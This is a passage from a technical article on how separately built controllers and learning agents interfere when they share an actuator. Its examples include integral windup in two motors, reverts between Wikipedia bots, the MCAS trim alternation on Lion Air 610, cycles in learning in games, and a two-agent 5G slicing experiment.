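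- **Replacement.** If each command overwrites the last one, the lever alternates even with no delay or lag.

With large steps, delay or lag, too much combined gain can make the lever swing around 21 while x − y drifts. Swings have the same cause when agents share a target, so giving both agents a target of 21 would stop the drift but not the swings.

### Two motors on one shaft

Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund's textbook *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition* shows that equal targets don't fully protect two controllers with integral action. In its example, two motors, each with its own speed controller, turn the same shaft.

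When two motors driving one shaft use proportional controllers, each controller's correction depends only on the present error. How quickly the shaft responds depends on the sum of the two gains plus the friction, and the motors share the load in proportion to their gains. If one gain is twice the other, a load that slows the shaft draws twice as much extra torque from that motor as from the other. However, the shaft normally settles at the wrong speed.

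In the textbook's simulation, both motors have identical controllers with integral action and the same target speed. The load increases at time 10, and the motors handle it. At time 20, a brief fault disturbs the second controller's speed measurement. The shaft returns to its target speed, but the first motor now carries much more of the load, and the second motor is braking.

The fault has a lasting effect because both controllers add up the same error. Their integral terms rise and fall together, so the difference between the terms changes only when their measurements differ. In the lever equations, if B's sensor reads 1 degree too high for 10 units of time, x − y grows by 10 and stays there after the sensor recovers. Each later fault moves it again, up or down. The shaft's speed contains no information about how the torque is split, so the feedback cannot restore the split, and the two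 torques can drift to almost any values.

A constant difference between two sensors' readings has the same effect as a difference between two targets. If two thermostats are both set to 21 degrees but one reads 0.2 degrees low, their efforts drift apart as if the targets were 0.2 degrees apart. Giving independently built agents the same target therefore prevents drift only if they also read the same measurement.

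Åström and Hägglund's remedy is to keep only one integrator. A single controller with integral action computes the total correction, and its output drives a proportional controller for each motor. They also suggest a simpler version, with integral action on one motor and only proportional control on the other. Either way, only one correction accumulates, so no hidden difference can build up.

The simpler version also resolves a conflict between targets. Suppose A keeps its integral action and B contributes only its present error, 20 − s. The lever settles at A's target of 22, with A contributing 24 and B contributing −2. B still pushes against A, but by a fixed amount. Choosing which agent keeps its integral action therefore also means choosing the target.

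### How limits end a standoff

Real commands have limits, so the two commands in a standoff can't keep moving apart forever. In the first simulation by Forsman and colleagues, two controllers with integral action have targets of 50 and 52. The output sits at 51 for about 80 minutes while one controller's command falls and the other's rises. Once the falling command reaches 0%, it can't offset further increases in the other command, and the remaining controller brings the output to its own target of 52.

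The flat line at 51 partly reflects the starting point, which Forsman and colleagues placed midway between the targets, and it also depends on moderate gains. Their settings give each loop a gain margin of about 9.5, so the pair easily satisfies the gain-margin rule. The commands drift at a rate proportional to the distance between the targets, so doubling that distance would end the standoff in about half the time.

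When one controller saturates, the lever moves to the other's target. Which one saturates first depends on the limits and the load. Suppose A and B on the shared lever again start at 10.5 each, with no effort cost. If neither contribution can fall below zero, B reaches its limit after 10.5 units of time and the lever moves to A's target of 22. If contributions can range from −50 to 50, A reaches its limit first and the lever moves to B's target of 20. Changing the allowed range for unrelated reasons can therefore reverse the result.

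Engineers sometimes use this effect on purpose. When hot-water and electric heating are paired, for example, it leaves only one controller active at a time. Plant operators call the period before one controller reaches its limit "fighting". The controllers need protection against windup. If the output should settle at one agreed value, Forsman and colleagues suggest a third controller that moves both targets together, keeping a fixed distance between them, until the output reaches that value.

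### When the latest command replaces the earlier one

Now suppose the lever holds whatever value an agent last wrote. A writes 22, B finds the lever above its target and writes 20, and A writes 22 again. The lever's value repeats every two writes. This cycle doesn't depend on the agents' gains, so lowering them has no effect as long as each agent writes its target.

Smaller moves help only partly. Suppose each agent reads the current value and moves the lever a fraction k of the way to its own target. After a few turns, the lever alternates between

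(a + (1 − k)b)/(2 − k) after A's move, and (b + (1 − k)a)/(2 − k) after B's move.

These two values differ by k(a − b)/(2 − k). With targets of 22 and 20, the swing is 2 for k = 1, 0.67 for k = 0.5 and 0.11 for k = 0.1. A smaller k shrinks the swing around 21 but does not remove it. The same swing appears when commands add and the agents take turns, because each move again starts from the current position.

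Every starting value leads to the same pair of values if k is between 0 and 2, because each full round multiplies any deviation by (1 − k)². If each agent acts when it detects the other's change, the alternation is a stable limit cycle, and switching between the agents' rules provides the nonlinearity that a limit cycle requires. If a clock fixes the turns, the alternation is strictly a forced oscillation.

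The timing of the writes determines what an observer sees. If both programs run every hour and B always runs a minute after A, the lever is at 20 for 59 minutes of every hour. An hourly log taken on the half-hour would read 20 every time and show no sign of A.

AI coding agents that work in one code repository could alternate in this way. Suppose one agent is told to keep a timeout at 30 seconds and another is told to keep it at 60. Each in turn fetches the latest version, finds the other's value and replaces it with its own. Git, the most common version-control program, reports a conflict when two agents change the same line starting from the same earlier version. It doesn't report one when each edit starts from the latest version, so the alternation would be visible only in the file's history.

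### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia has a large public record of programs that overwrite each other's edits. These programs, called bots, change pages automatically, and each new version of a page replaces the last. An edit that restores an earlier version is called a revert.

In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted such reverts in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years. On average, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on the English edition, 24 times on the German and 185 times on the Portuguese. Successive reverts by a pair of bots were typically about a month apart. Pairs of bots tended to revert each other back and forth, while in pairs of human editors one person usually did most of the reverting. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate and that bots designed to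 collaborate could end up in lasting disagreement.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed this in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, using a new dataset they built. It covers seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and contains 561,936 reverts between bots in articles. In about 94% of them, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. Only 1.5% belonged to exchanges in which the same two bots made more than two reverts on one page. The median revert undid an edit that was 62 days old.

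Most of the reverts between bots were maintenance. On Wikipedia, an old or alternative title redirects readers to the article's current title. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a program called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This appears in the data as one bot reverting another, but both bots ran the same code for the same purpose, and the target changed because editors renamed the article. Redirects of this kind and links between language editions account for 95.8% of the reverts between bots in articles.

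The two studies also measured back-and-forth behaviour differently, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all the articles they edited. Two redirect bots that work on thousands of pages will sometimes undo each other's edits, even if no single page ever switches back and forth. Geiger and Halfaker counted reverts per pair on each page, which is the right way to measure a cycle because each page is a separate actuator.

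Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflict, or at most 4% under their most cautious assumptions. Even Tsvetkova and colleagues found that most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between languages, and they believed this disagreement had ended after 2013, when a central database took over those links.

A few of the remaining cases were true cycles. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote every link in long form. FrescoBot ran every month or two and shortened these links, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The two made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012. Because FrescoBot's changes lasted a day at most, readers would nearly always have seen Mathbot's version. The alternation ended only when someone raised it on a discussion page and a developer changed the code.

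The fastest cycle came from a bug in CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links. In July 2016 it deleted part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT restored the missing text, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots reverted each other 41 times on one page in four days, about once every two and a half hours, and 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II's edit notes still described the deletions as rescued sources, so searching the notes alone would not have revealed the problem. CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

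Another alternation began when an administrator changed the target for only one of two bots. In August 2009 editors decided to use a longer name for a category of video games. The administrator told Cydebot to move the pages but left in place an outdated redirect that RussBot followed. RussBot moved the pages back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer soon noticed and removed the redirect.

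The editors themselves disagreed about other links in Mathbot's lists. Mathematics editors wanted an index that included links to redirects, while other editors ran bots that replaced such links. After two months of debate, they agreed that the main lists would follow the general guidelines and the mathematics editors would keep separate lists elsewhere. Each target then had its own pages, so the bots no longer shared an actuator.

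### Pilots and automatic trim on Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operating as Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the official Indonesian investigation, records second by second how the pilots and an automatic system moved the same part of the aircraft in opposite directions.

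That part was the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail. Its position is called the pitch trim, and lower values mean the nose is pushed further down. The pilots could move the stabilizer with electric switches, and a function called MCAS could also move it to lower the nose when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, and on this flight the left sensor read about 21° higher than the right.

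The pilots' switches had priority, and using them stopped and reset MCAS. If the measured angle was still too high 5 seconds later, MCAS gave another nose-down command. The sensor's offset kept its reading high, so the pilots' trimming could not remove the error that MCAS was responding to. The priority rule was an arbiter, but each override was temporary, so the pilots' commands and MCAS's commands alternated.

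KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots in the roughly six and a half minutes from when the crew retracted the flaps to the end of the recording. The table gives some of these exchanges. Where the pilots trimmed twice in a row, it adds the two inputs together.

| Start of automatic command (UTC) | Automatic nose-down | Pilots' nose-up | Trim afterwards |
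|---|---|---|---|
| 23:25:40 | 6 s | 8 s | 6.3 |
| 23:26:17 | 4 s | 4 s | 5.6 |
| 23:27:29 | 5 s | 6 s | 5.5 |
| 23:28:44 | 4 s | 6 s | 5.7 |
| 23:29:53 | 6 s | 3 s | 4.5 |
| 23:30:18 | 6 s | 9 s | 5.5 |
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 |

For the first five minutes, MCAS and the pilots kept alternating at fairly regular intervals, with the automatic commands starting about 16 seconds apart on average. MCAS typically ran for about 5 seconds, the pilots trimmed back for about 6, and the reset took another 5. The pilots had to trim for longer because, with the flaps retracted, their switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did.

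The alternating trim commands from MCAS and the pilots were not a limit cycle in the strict sense, because nothing fixed the size or centre of the swing. Each command moved the trim from its current position, and the size of MCAS's commands did not depend on that position. The trim therefore stayed in a safe range only while the pilots fully cancelled each MCAS command. According to KNKT, the design assumed that crews would do so.

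At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. From 23:31:00, four automatic commands lasted a total of 23 seconds, and the nose-up inputs made in response lasted a total of 10 seconds. The alternation had become a drift, with the trim falling from 5.4 to 0.3, close to the end of its range. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, likewise reports that the crew countered more than 20 automatic commands but did not fully counter the last few.

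The evening before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same sensor fault. Automatic nose-down and manual nose-up commands alternated on that flight too. The alternation stopped at about 10,000 feet, where the record shows the effect of the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor from both the pilots' switches and MCAS. At about 17,000 feet the motor was working again, and the alternation returned until the crew cut the power once more. They trimmed the aircraft with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed.

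## Opposed objectives and cycles that smaller steps do not remove

When the agents' commands add, a low enough combined gain stops the oscillation, whether their targets are the same or different. If their objectives are opposed, lower gain may only slow the oscillation.

### A lamp with two switches

Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and another at the top, and is on when the two switches are in different positions. Every evening agent A sets one switch and agent B sets the other, and neither sees the other's choice first. A wants the lamp on and B wants it off.

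No pair of switch positions meets both controllers' objectives. When both switches are up, the lamp is off, and A does better by moving its switch down. B then does better by moving its switch down too. After that, A does better by moving its switch back up, and B does better by doing the same. These four best responses return both switches to their starting positions.

The agents can also choose at random. Let A put its switch up with probability ½ + x and B with probability ½ + y. The chance of light is then

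(½ + x)(½ − y) + (½ − x)(½ + y) = ½ − 2xy

If x and y are both zero, the chance is ½, and neither agent can change it alone. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

Suppose each agent follows the gradient of its own result, as on the shared lever in the previous section:

dx/dt = −2y

dy/dt = 2x

On the lever, each agent lowered its contribution when the other raised its own. Here, A lowers x when y rises, but B raises y when x rises.

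The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−2y) + 2y(2x), which is zero. The point (x, y) therefore circles the equilibrium without getting closer to it. On a circle of radius r, the chance of light swings between ½ − r² and ½ + r², or between 41% and 59% for a radius of 0.3. This neutral cycle occurs while the controllers are learning, not while they are in use.

### Why smaller steps only slow the spiral

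Software learns in steps. If both agents use a step size η and move at the same time,

x(t+1) = x(t) − 2ηy(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + 2ηx(t)

Squaring and adding these equations shows that each round multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 4η². The distance grows because each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it always ends outside the circle.

| Step size η | Growth of squared distance per round | Rounds per lap | Growth of distance per lap | Rounds until the distance is ten times larger |
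|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 32 | 87% | 117 |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 314 | 6.5% | 11,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004% | 3,142 | 0.6% | 1.15 million |

With steps one tenth the size, the spiral takes a hundred times as many rounds to grow equally far. No positive step size makes it shrink, whereas the website's server agents settled as soon as their combined gain fell below the limit.

The spiral grows until each probability reaches its limits of 0 and 1, and then both probabilities keep sweeping across the whole range. If the agents take turns, so that B updates using A's new probability, the outward spiral becomes a neutral cycle again. The agents still don't settle, although taking turns was enough to settle the Cournot firms.

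### The part that pulls and the part that rotates

Near an equilibrium, the agents' rates of change are approximately linear in their deviations from it. The matrix of coefficients is the Jacobian, J. For the lamp, J has the rows (0, −2) and (2, 0).

Any such matrix J is the sum of a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part R = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. If z is the list of the agents' deviations from the equilibrium, their squared distance from it changes at the rate 2zᵀJz. Since zᵀRz is zero for every z, only S can move the agents closer to the equilibrium or further away, while R rotates them around it. The shared lever's Jacobian is symmetric when the agents have equal gains, and the lamp's is antisymmetric.

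Most real cases mix the two. Suppose the rows are (−p, −r) and (r, −p), so p is the strength of the pull and r the speed of rotation. Each step then multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηp)² + η²r², which is below 1 if

η < 2p/(p² + r²)

Any pull therefore makes some step size safe, but the step must be very small if the rotation is fast. When there is no pull (p = 0), as in the lamp example, no step size is safe.

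In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work that splits a game's whole payoff table in a related way, into a potential part and a harmonic part. In a potential game, any agent that improves its own payoff by changing its action also raises a function shared by all the agents, so they are in effect maximizing the same thing. In a harmonic game, at every combination of actions, the gains and losses that agents would get by each changing its action alone sum to zero when suitably weighted. The lamp is harmonic because, at any setting of the switches, one agent would gain by flipping its switch and the other would lose the same amount by flipping its own.

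### Averages can settle while play does not

Over one lap of the circle, x and y both average zero and the lamp is on half the time. These averages match the equilibrium values even though the agents never reach equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) that this happens under a broad family of learning rules. Each agent keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays the mixture of actions that maximizes this total minus a penalty. The penalty, called a regularizer, usually discourages the agent from relying on a few actions. One choice of penalty gives the multiplicative weights rule that the travellers used in the routing game, and another gives a form of gradient learning.

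Their main theorem covers two-agent zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, with an equilibrium that uses every action. In these games, almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof uses two facts. First, each agent's totals change at rates that depend only on what the other agent does, so a set of starting points in the space of totals keeps the same volume as it moves, though its shape can change. Second, a quantity similar to the distance from equilibrium stays constant, which keeps the differences between the totals bounded. Henri Poincaré proved that when a motion is bounded and preserves volume, almost every path keeps returning close to where it started.

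Recurrence of this kind is not a limit cycle, because a stable limit cycle would draw nearby paths onto a single curve and shrink the volume they occupy to zero. With more than two actions, the path may keep returning close to its starting point without ever repeating exactly.

The theorem is relevant to separately built agents because it holds even if each uses a different penalty and measures its payoffs on a different scale. It also extends to networks of agents that play zero-sum games in pairs. But it assumes continuous time, and discrete steps can turn recurrence into an outward spiral, as in the lamp example. Agents gradually stop using actions that no equilibrium uses, and play continues among the rest. Play converges only if the game has a unique equilibrium and no agent randomizes in it.

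Judged by its regret, each agent appears to perform very well throughout. Regret is the average amount by which the best fixed strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten the agent's actual play. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the other agents do. Two owners who checked only regret would conclude that their agents had learned well, even though the chance of light kept swinging. As in the routing game, only a measure of the variation would show them the problem.

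### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the agents' average behavior doesn't settle under fictitious play, where each agent chooses its best response to the frequencies of the other's past actions.

In a simple version, two agents each choose setting 1, 2 or 3. A earns 1 if it chooses the same setting as B, and nothing otherwise. B earns 1 if it chooses the setting after A's, with 1 following 3, and nothing otherwise. At the only equilibrium, both choose at random, picking each setting a third of the time, and each earns ⅓ on average.

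Under fictitious play, the agents typically end up in a six-step cycle. With A's setting listed first, the cycle is (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,1) and back to (1,1). B repeatedly moves one setting ahead, and A catches up.

The steps keep getting longer. An agent switches only when the total that its new action would have earned catches up with the total for its old one. Adding up these totals gives the length of each step in terms of earlier ones:

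T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−3)

In the long run, each step lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, and each lap about 9.9 times as long. By the time a step ends, it makes up about 32% of the history, so it shifts the averages however long the agents have been playing. For the lamp, the same calculation gives T(n) = T(n−1), so the steps have equal lengths and each new one changes the average less.

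Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, describe earlier work by Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström on two-agent games with an equilibrium that uses every action. If play follows a stable cycle in these games, its average converges to an equilibrium when the cycle has four steps but doesn't converge when the cycle is longer.

The agents in Shapley's game gain from cycling. The cycle avoids the three combinations in which neither agent earns anything. One of them earns 1 at every step, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with ⅔ at equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou report a result by Robert Kleinberg and colleagues on a three-agent game with a similar six-step cycle, in which the payoff on the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at equilibrium. Damping such a cycle would leave the agents worse off unless the movement itself does harm,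 such as wearing a valve. In the lamp, neither agent gains or loses on average by cycling, so damping does not leave them worse off.

### Which cycles are stable

Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test for whether a proposed cycle attracts play from nearby starting points. It starts with a graph with one node for each combination of actions. An arrow connects one node to another if a single agent can make that change without reducing its own payoff. Any repeating sequence of play has to follow the arrows.

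The test then tracks the running totals. While the agents stay at one combination, each total grows at a constant rate, and the step ends when another action's total equals the current action's. The totals at the end of a step are therefore a fixed matrix times the totals at its start. Multiplying the matrices for all the steps gives a matrix M for the full cycle.

The cycle is stable if M meets these conditions:

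- M has a real eigenvalue λ that is greater than 1 and larger in size than all its other eigenvalues.
- The corresponding eigenvector is a pattern of totals that one lap enlarges without changing its proportions. Starting from this pattern, play has to visit the combinations in the right order and spend some time at each.

The eigenvalue λ is the ratio of each lap's length to the previous one's. It is about 9.9 in the version of Shapley's game above and 1 in the lamp. The lamp's cycle persists because play that starts nearby also cycles forever, but it isn't stable because each path keeps its own size. A stable cycle needs λ above 1 because the dynamics preserve volume. If the totals stayed bounded, nearby paths couldn't converge to the cycle, so the totals have to keep growing.

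A simpler test for stability needs no matrices. A cycle of more than four steps is stable if the only arrow out of each step leads to the next one. Shapley's cycle meets this condition if the three combinations outside it have payoffs slightly below zero.

Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that the same cycles are stable under the continuous-time versions of fictitious play and of multiplicative weights. A designer can therefore apply the test without knowing which of these two rules the agents use. But the test only checks a given cycle, and nobody knows whether there is an efficient way to find one. It also doesn't cover chaotic play.

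In *Swim till You Sink*, Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) calculate how likely noisy learners are to end up in each group of combinations of actions that has no arrows leading out of it. If the agents start from definite actions rather than random mixtures, the calculation takes little longer than reading the payoff table.

### Limits on what any learning rule can do

The main obstacle to solving the problem with better learning rules is that separately built agents usually don't know each other's payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a rule uncoupled if an agent's moves depend on its own payoffs but not on the others'. In 2003 they proved that no smooth, uncoupled rule based only on the current strategies leads to equilibrium in every game.

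*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the corresponding mistake in machine learning. Developers often treat the other agents as part of the environment and apply a method designed for a single learner. This is correct only if the other agents are frozen rather than learning too.

In 2006, Hart and Mas-Colell used memory and randomness to avoid the limits of their earlier result. In one of their rules, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Play can settle only where every agent is making a best response, and random search eventually finds such a combination if one exists. The lamp example has none, because its equilibrium requires randomizing. The search can also take a very long time, since ten agents with ten actions each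 have ten billion possible combinations.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved a limit that applies even to agents that know everyone's payoffs. Their game has two agents with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop in the space of possible strategies, which has no holes. A continuous rule that carried every starting point to the loop, and let strategies rest or repeat only there, would have to shrink a space without holes onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible. Some starting points therefore never reach the loop.

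Milionis and colleagues showed that this limit also holds for near-equilibria, where no agent can gain more than about 0.09 by changing its strategy alone, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. For these near-equilibria, the failure also occurs in games whose payoffs are close to those of the original example.

The theorem doesn't cover rules that use randomness or memory of past play. A loop of exact equilibria is also rare. For nearly all games, Milionis and colleagues give a trivial rule that works, in which the agents choose one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it. In the lamp example, both agents would move to ½. In a larger game, somebody first has to compute an equilibrium, and all the agents have to use the same one.

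In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue that the real barrier is computation, because the impossibility theorem depends on both a rare kind of game and a strict definition of convergence. They conjecture that no rule with efficiently computable steps converges to equilibrium in every game, unless computing equilibria is easy, which most researchers doubt. They support the conjecture for two families of rules but show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it in general.

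These results all concern rules that would have to work in every game. Two particular agents can still settle in a particular game, and several methods work for the lamp.

### Extrapolating the other agent's last move

A plain learner reacts to the other agent's position, which has changed by the time the learner has moved. If each agent could react to the other's next position instead, the lamp's spiral would turn inward, and each round would divide the squared distance by 1 + 4η². The agents don't know that position in advance, but they can estimate it.

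Optimistic learning assumes that the other agent will repeat its last move. If y went from y(t−1) to y(t), the forecast for the next round is 2y(t) − y(t−1). The update becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − 2η(2y(t) − y(t−1))

y(t+1) = y(t) + 2η(2x(t) − x(t−1))

Suppose η = 0.1 and (x, y) has just moved from (0.3, 0) to (0.3, 0.06). A forecasts that y will rise to 0.12, so it changes x to 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.276. B forecasts that x will stay at 0.3, so it changes y to 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12. The squared distance from the origin falls from 0.0936 to 0.0906. A plain step would have taken the agents to (0.288, 0.12) and raised the squared distance to 0.0973.

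In the long run, for step sizes up to ¼, each optimistic round multiplies the squared distance by

(1 + √(1 − 16η²))/2

For small steps this is about 1 − 4η², compared with 1 + 4η² for the plain learner. Above a step size of about 0.289 the agents spiral outward again. Optimism therefore restores the usual behavior, in which the agents settle if the step is small enough.

The extragradient method reaches a similar result in two stages. Both agents take a trial step and observe the slopes at the trial point, then use those slopes to step from their original position. Each round therefore needs two exchanges instead of one.

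Optimistic learning can still be extremely slow. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) track an energy that measures how far play is from equilibrium in zero-sum games. This energy stays constant under continuous-time learning and never falls with plain steps. Optimistic steps always reduce it, by an amount roughly proportional to η² (the step size squared) times the variance of each agent's payoffs across its actions, weighted by how often it plays them. If an agent plays one action almost all the time, this variance is tiny and the energy barely falls.

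The method is therefore slow when the equilibrium requires an agent to play some action rarely. If δ is the smallest probability at equilibrium, the time needed can grow exponentially with 1/δ. For example, a factor of e^(1/δ) is about 7 when δ is ½ and about 22,000 when δ is 0.1. The lamp is the easy case because both probabilities are ½.

Whether slow convergence matters depends on how convergence is measured. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, there is a two-action game in which optimistic learners stay far from the equilibrium strategies throughout. In the same class of games, however, at least one round is close to equilibrium in payoffs, meaning that neither agent could gain much by changing its strategy. This guarantee improves roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. For a shared actuator, distance from the equilibrium strategies may matter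 more, because it determines how far the actuator still moves.

In work published in October 2026, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that optimistic and extragradient learners also converge in harmonic games, which can have more than two agents and payoffs that are not zero-sum. Convergence is at a linear rate, meaning that an upper bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant fraction each round. Plain learners move away from equilibrium geometrically in the harmonic games where agents interact only in pairs. The optimistic agents may use different step sizes and different penalties, which suits separately built systems. The theorem requires very small steps and a regularity condition on the game, and the rate depends on the game and the starting point. The theorem doesn't apply to games that also have a potential part, as most payoff tables do.

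### Pulling towards the centre

The second cure is to add a penalty that pulls each agent toward a probability of ½. Suppose the penalty is ½p times the agent's squared distance from ½. A's update becomes x(t+1) = x(t) − 2ηy(t) − ηpx(t), and B's changes in the same way. Each round now multiplies x² + y² by (1 − ηp)² + 4η². With η = 0.1 and p = 0.5 this factor is 0.9425, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. With p = 0.2 the factor is 1.0004, so the penalty is slightly too weak.

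In the symmetrical lamp, the pull leads to the true equilibrium because the equilibrium is at the centre. If the equilibrium is elsewhere, the pull shifts the resting point away from it. Suppose we add 0.4x to A's payoff, which rewards A for having its switch up. At equilibrium, A's switch is then up 50% of the time and B's 70%. With p = 0.5, A settles at 54.7% and B at 68.8%, and with p = 2 both settle at 60%. A stronger pull damps the rotation more but moves the agents further from the equilibrium.

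One way to avoid the shift is to pull each agent towards its own slowly updated average instead of a fixed centre. When the agents are at rest, the average equals the current value, so the pull vanishes. In the lamp example, this still gives an inward spiral if the steps are small and the average follows slowly enough.

Forgetting and noise can have a similar effect without an added penalty. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) studied a flexible learning rule in games with two agents and two actions in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*. In games with a cycle of best responses, like the lamp, agents that adapted quickly commonly ended in limit cycles or chaos. Agents that forgot past payoffs quickly or responded weakly to them settled near the centre of the strategy space, possibly far from the equilibrium. An actuator can therefore be steady even though the agents have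 not found a good solution.

### When only one agent changes its rule

The owner of one agent may be unable to change the others. The table shows each method's long-run effect on the lamp, with η = 0.1 and, where there is a pull, p = 0.5.

| Learning rule | Average change in squared distance per round | Effect on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | +4.0% | doubles in 35 rounds |
| Both optimistic | −4.2% | halves in 33 rounds |
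| Both extragradient | −3.8% | halves in 35 rounds |
| Both with a pull | −5.8% | halves in 23 rounds |
| One optimistic, one plain | +0.17% | doubles in 800 rounds |
| One with a pull, one plain | −1.0% | halves in 138 rounds |

Making only one agent optimistic removes nearly all of the outward spiral but can't produce an inward one. For small steps, the squared distance grows by about 16η⁴ per round, so the lamp's cycle is close to neutral. The convergence theorems of Lazarsfeld and colleagues assume that every agent is optimistic.

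A pull on one side can still settle the lamp, although more slowly. If only A has a pull and the agents use step sizes η_A and η_B, the average factor per round is 1 − η_A·p + 4η_A·η_B. The spiral turns inward only if p exceeds 4η_B. This condition depends on B's step size but not A's, so A's owner has to know how fast B learns. If B's owner later doubles B's step size, A's pull may no longer be strong enough, even though A is unchanged.

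## Experiments with separately built controllers in communication networks and traffic

In theory, two agents with opposed objectives can circle an equilibrium forever. In a real network, delays, step sizes and limits also affect their behavior. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran such a pair of agents on working network software in a 5G experiment. The agents interfered with each other, but neither the measurements nor the accompanying proof establishes a limit cycle.

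### Two agents on a 5G test network

A 5G base station divides its frequency band into small pieces called resource blocks. The test cell had 51 blocks and two slices, which are groups of users with separate service guarantees. Traffic in the first slice had to arrive within 18 milliseconds, and the second slice had to receive at least 8 megabits per second. Each slice had a quota, the most blocks it could use at a time. Whenever the sum of the quotas exceeded a cap, the base station scaled both down.

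Every five seconds, the delay agent raised the first slice's quota by two blocks if traffic was arriving late, and did the same for the second slice if it was receiving too little data. When both slices were comfortably within their targets, the agent moved the quotas back towards a normal level. The energy agent controlled the cap, lowering it by two blocks when traffic used less than 72% of it and raising it by two when traffic used more than 92%.

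These rules form a loop because the energy agent removes the headroom that the delay agent creates. Neither agent received information about the other.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ran four arrangements five times each, for 360 seconds per run. Each run began with a minute of steady traffic, followed by two identical load cycles. In each cycle, the first slice's traffic rose from 15 to 22 Mbit/s for 90 seconds, then fell back for 60. The table gives averages. Movement is in blocks, measured after the first 40 seconds.

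| Arrangement | Movement of first quota | Movement of cap | Movement of cap in second load cycle | Delay target missed | Throughput target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Delay agent alone | 19.0 | 0 | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents and an arbiter | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

The researchers first had to write their own enforcement to make the actuator work, because the standard control path in the open-source software they used acknowledged commands to change a slice but did not carry them out. They confirmed that raising one phone's quota from 13 to 38 blocks raised its throughput from 17.0 to 43.1 Mbit/s. Without this check, they could have recorded two agents issuing commands that had no effect.

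### What the comparison leaves open

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang base their main conclusion on the cap, which moved by 0 blocks with one agent and 8.4 with two. However, the single-agent runs used only the delay agent, which cannot change the cap, so the cap would have stayed still in those runs anyway. They state that the movement disappears when either agent runs alone, but none of their four arrangements tests the energy agent by itself. That agent might have moved the cap just as far in response to the changing traffic.

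The first quota moved less with both agents running (10.4 blocks) than with the delay agent alone (19.0), and the second slice missed its throughput target less often. The delay agent probably did more harm alone because it could not meet its target. The simulated radio was so noisy that traffic missed the 18-millisecond target in more than 80% of measurements even with fixed settings. The agent therefore kept raising the quota in response to an error it could not remove.

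The quotas may not fully explain the lost throughput either. The second slice started with 18 blocks. If its quota did not fall, scaling would have left it with at least 12 in the single-agent runs. That should have been enough, since 13 blocks carried 17 Mbit/s, twice the target, in the earlier check. Either the agent also lowered the second quota, or something else starved the slice. The simulator sometimes starved one of the two phones in other tests, but at a much higher processor load than in the agent runs.

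The cap also moved less over time. Its movement averaged 18.8 blocks over the whole run, 8.4 after the first 40 seconds and 2.0 from 210 seconds onward. During the second load cycle, which covered the last two and a half minutes, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. One step is two blocks, so the cap stayed within a single step in four of them.

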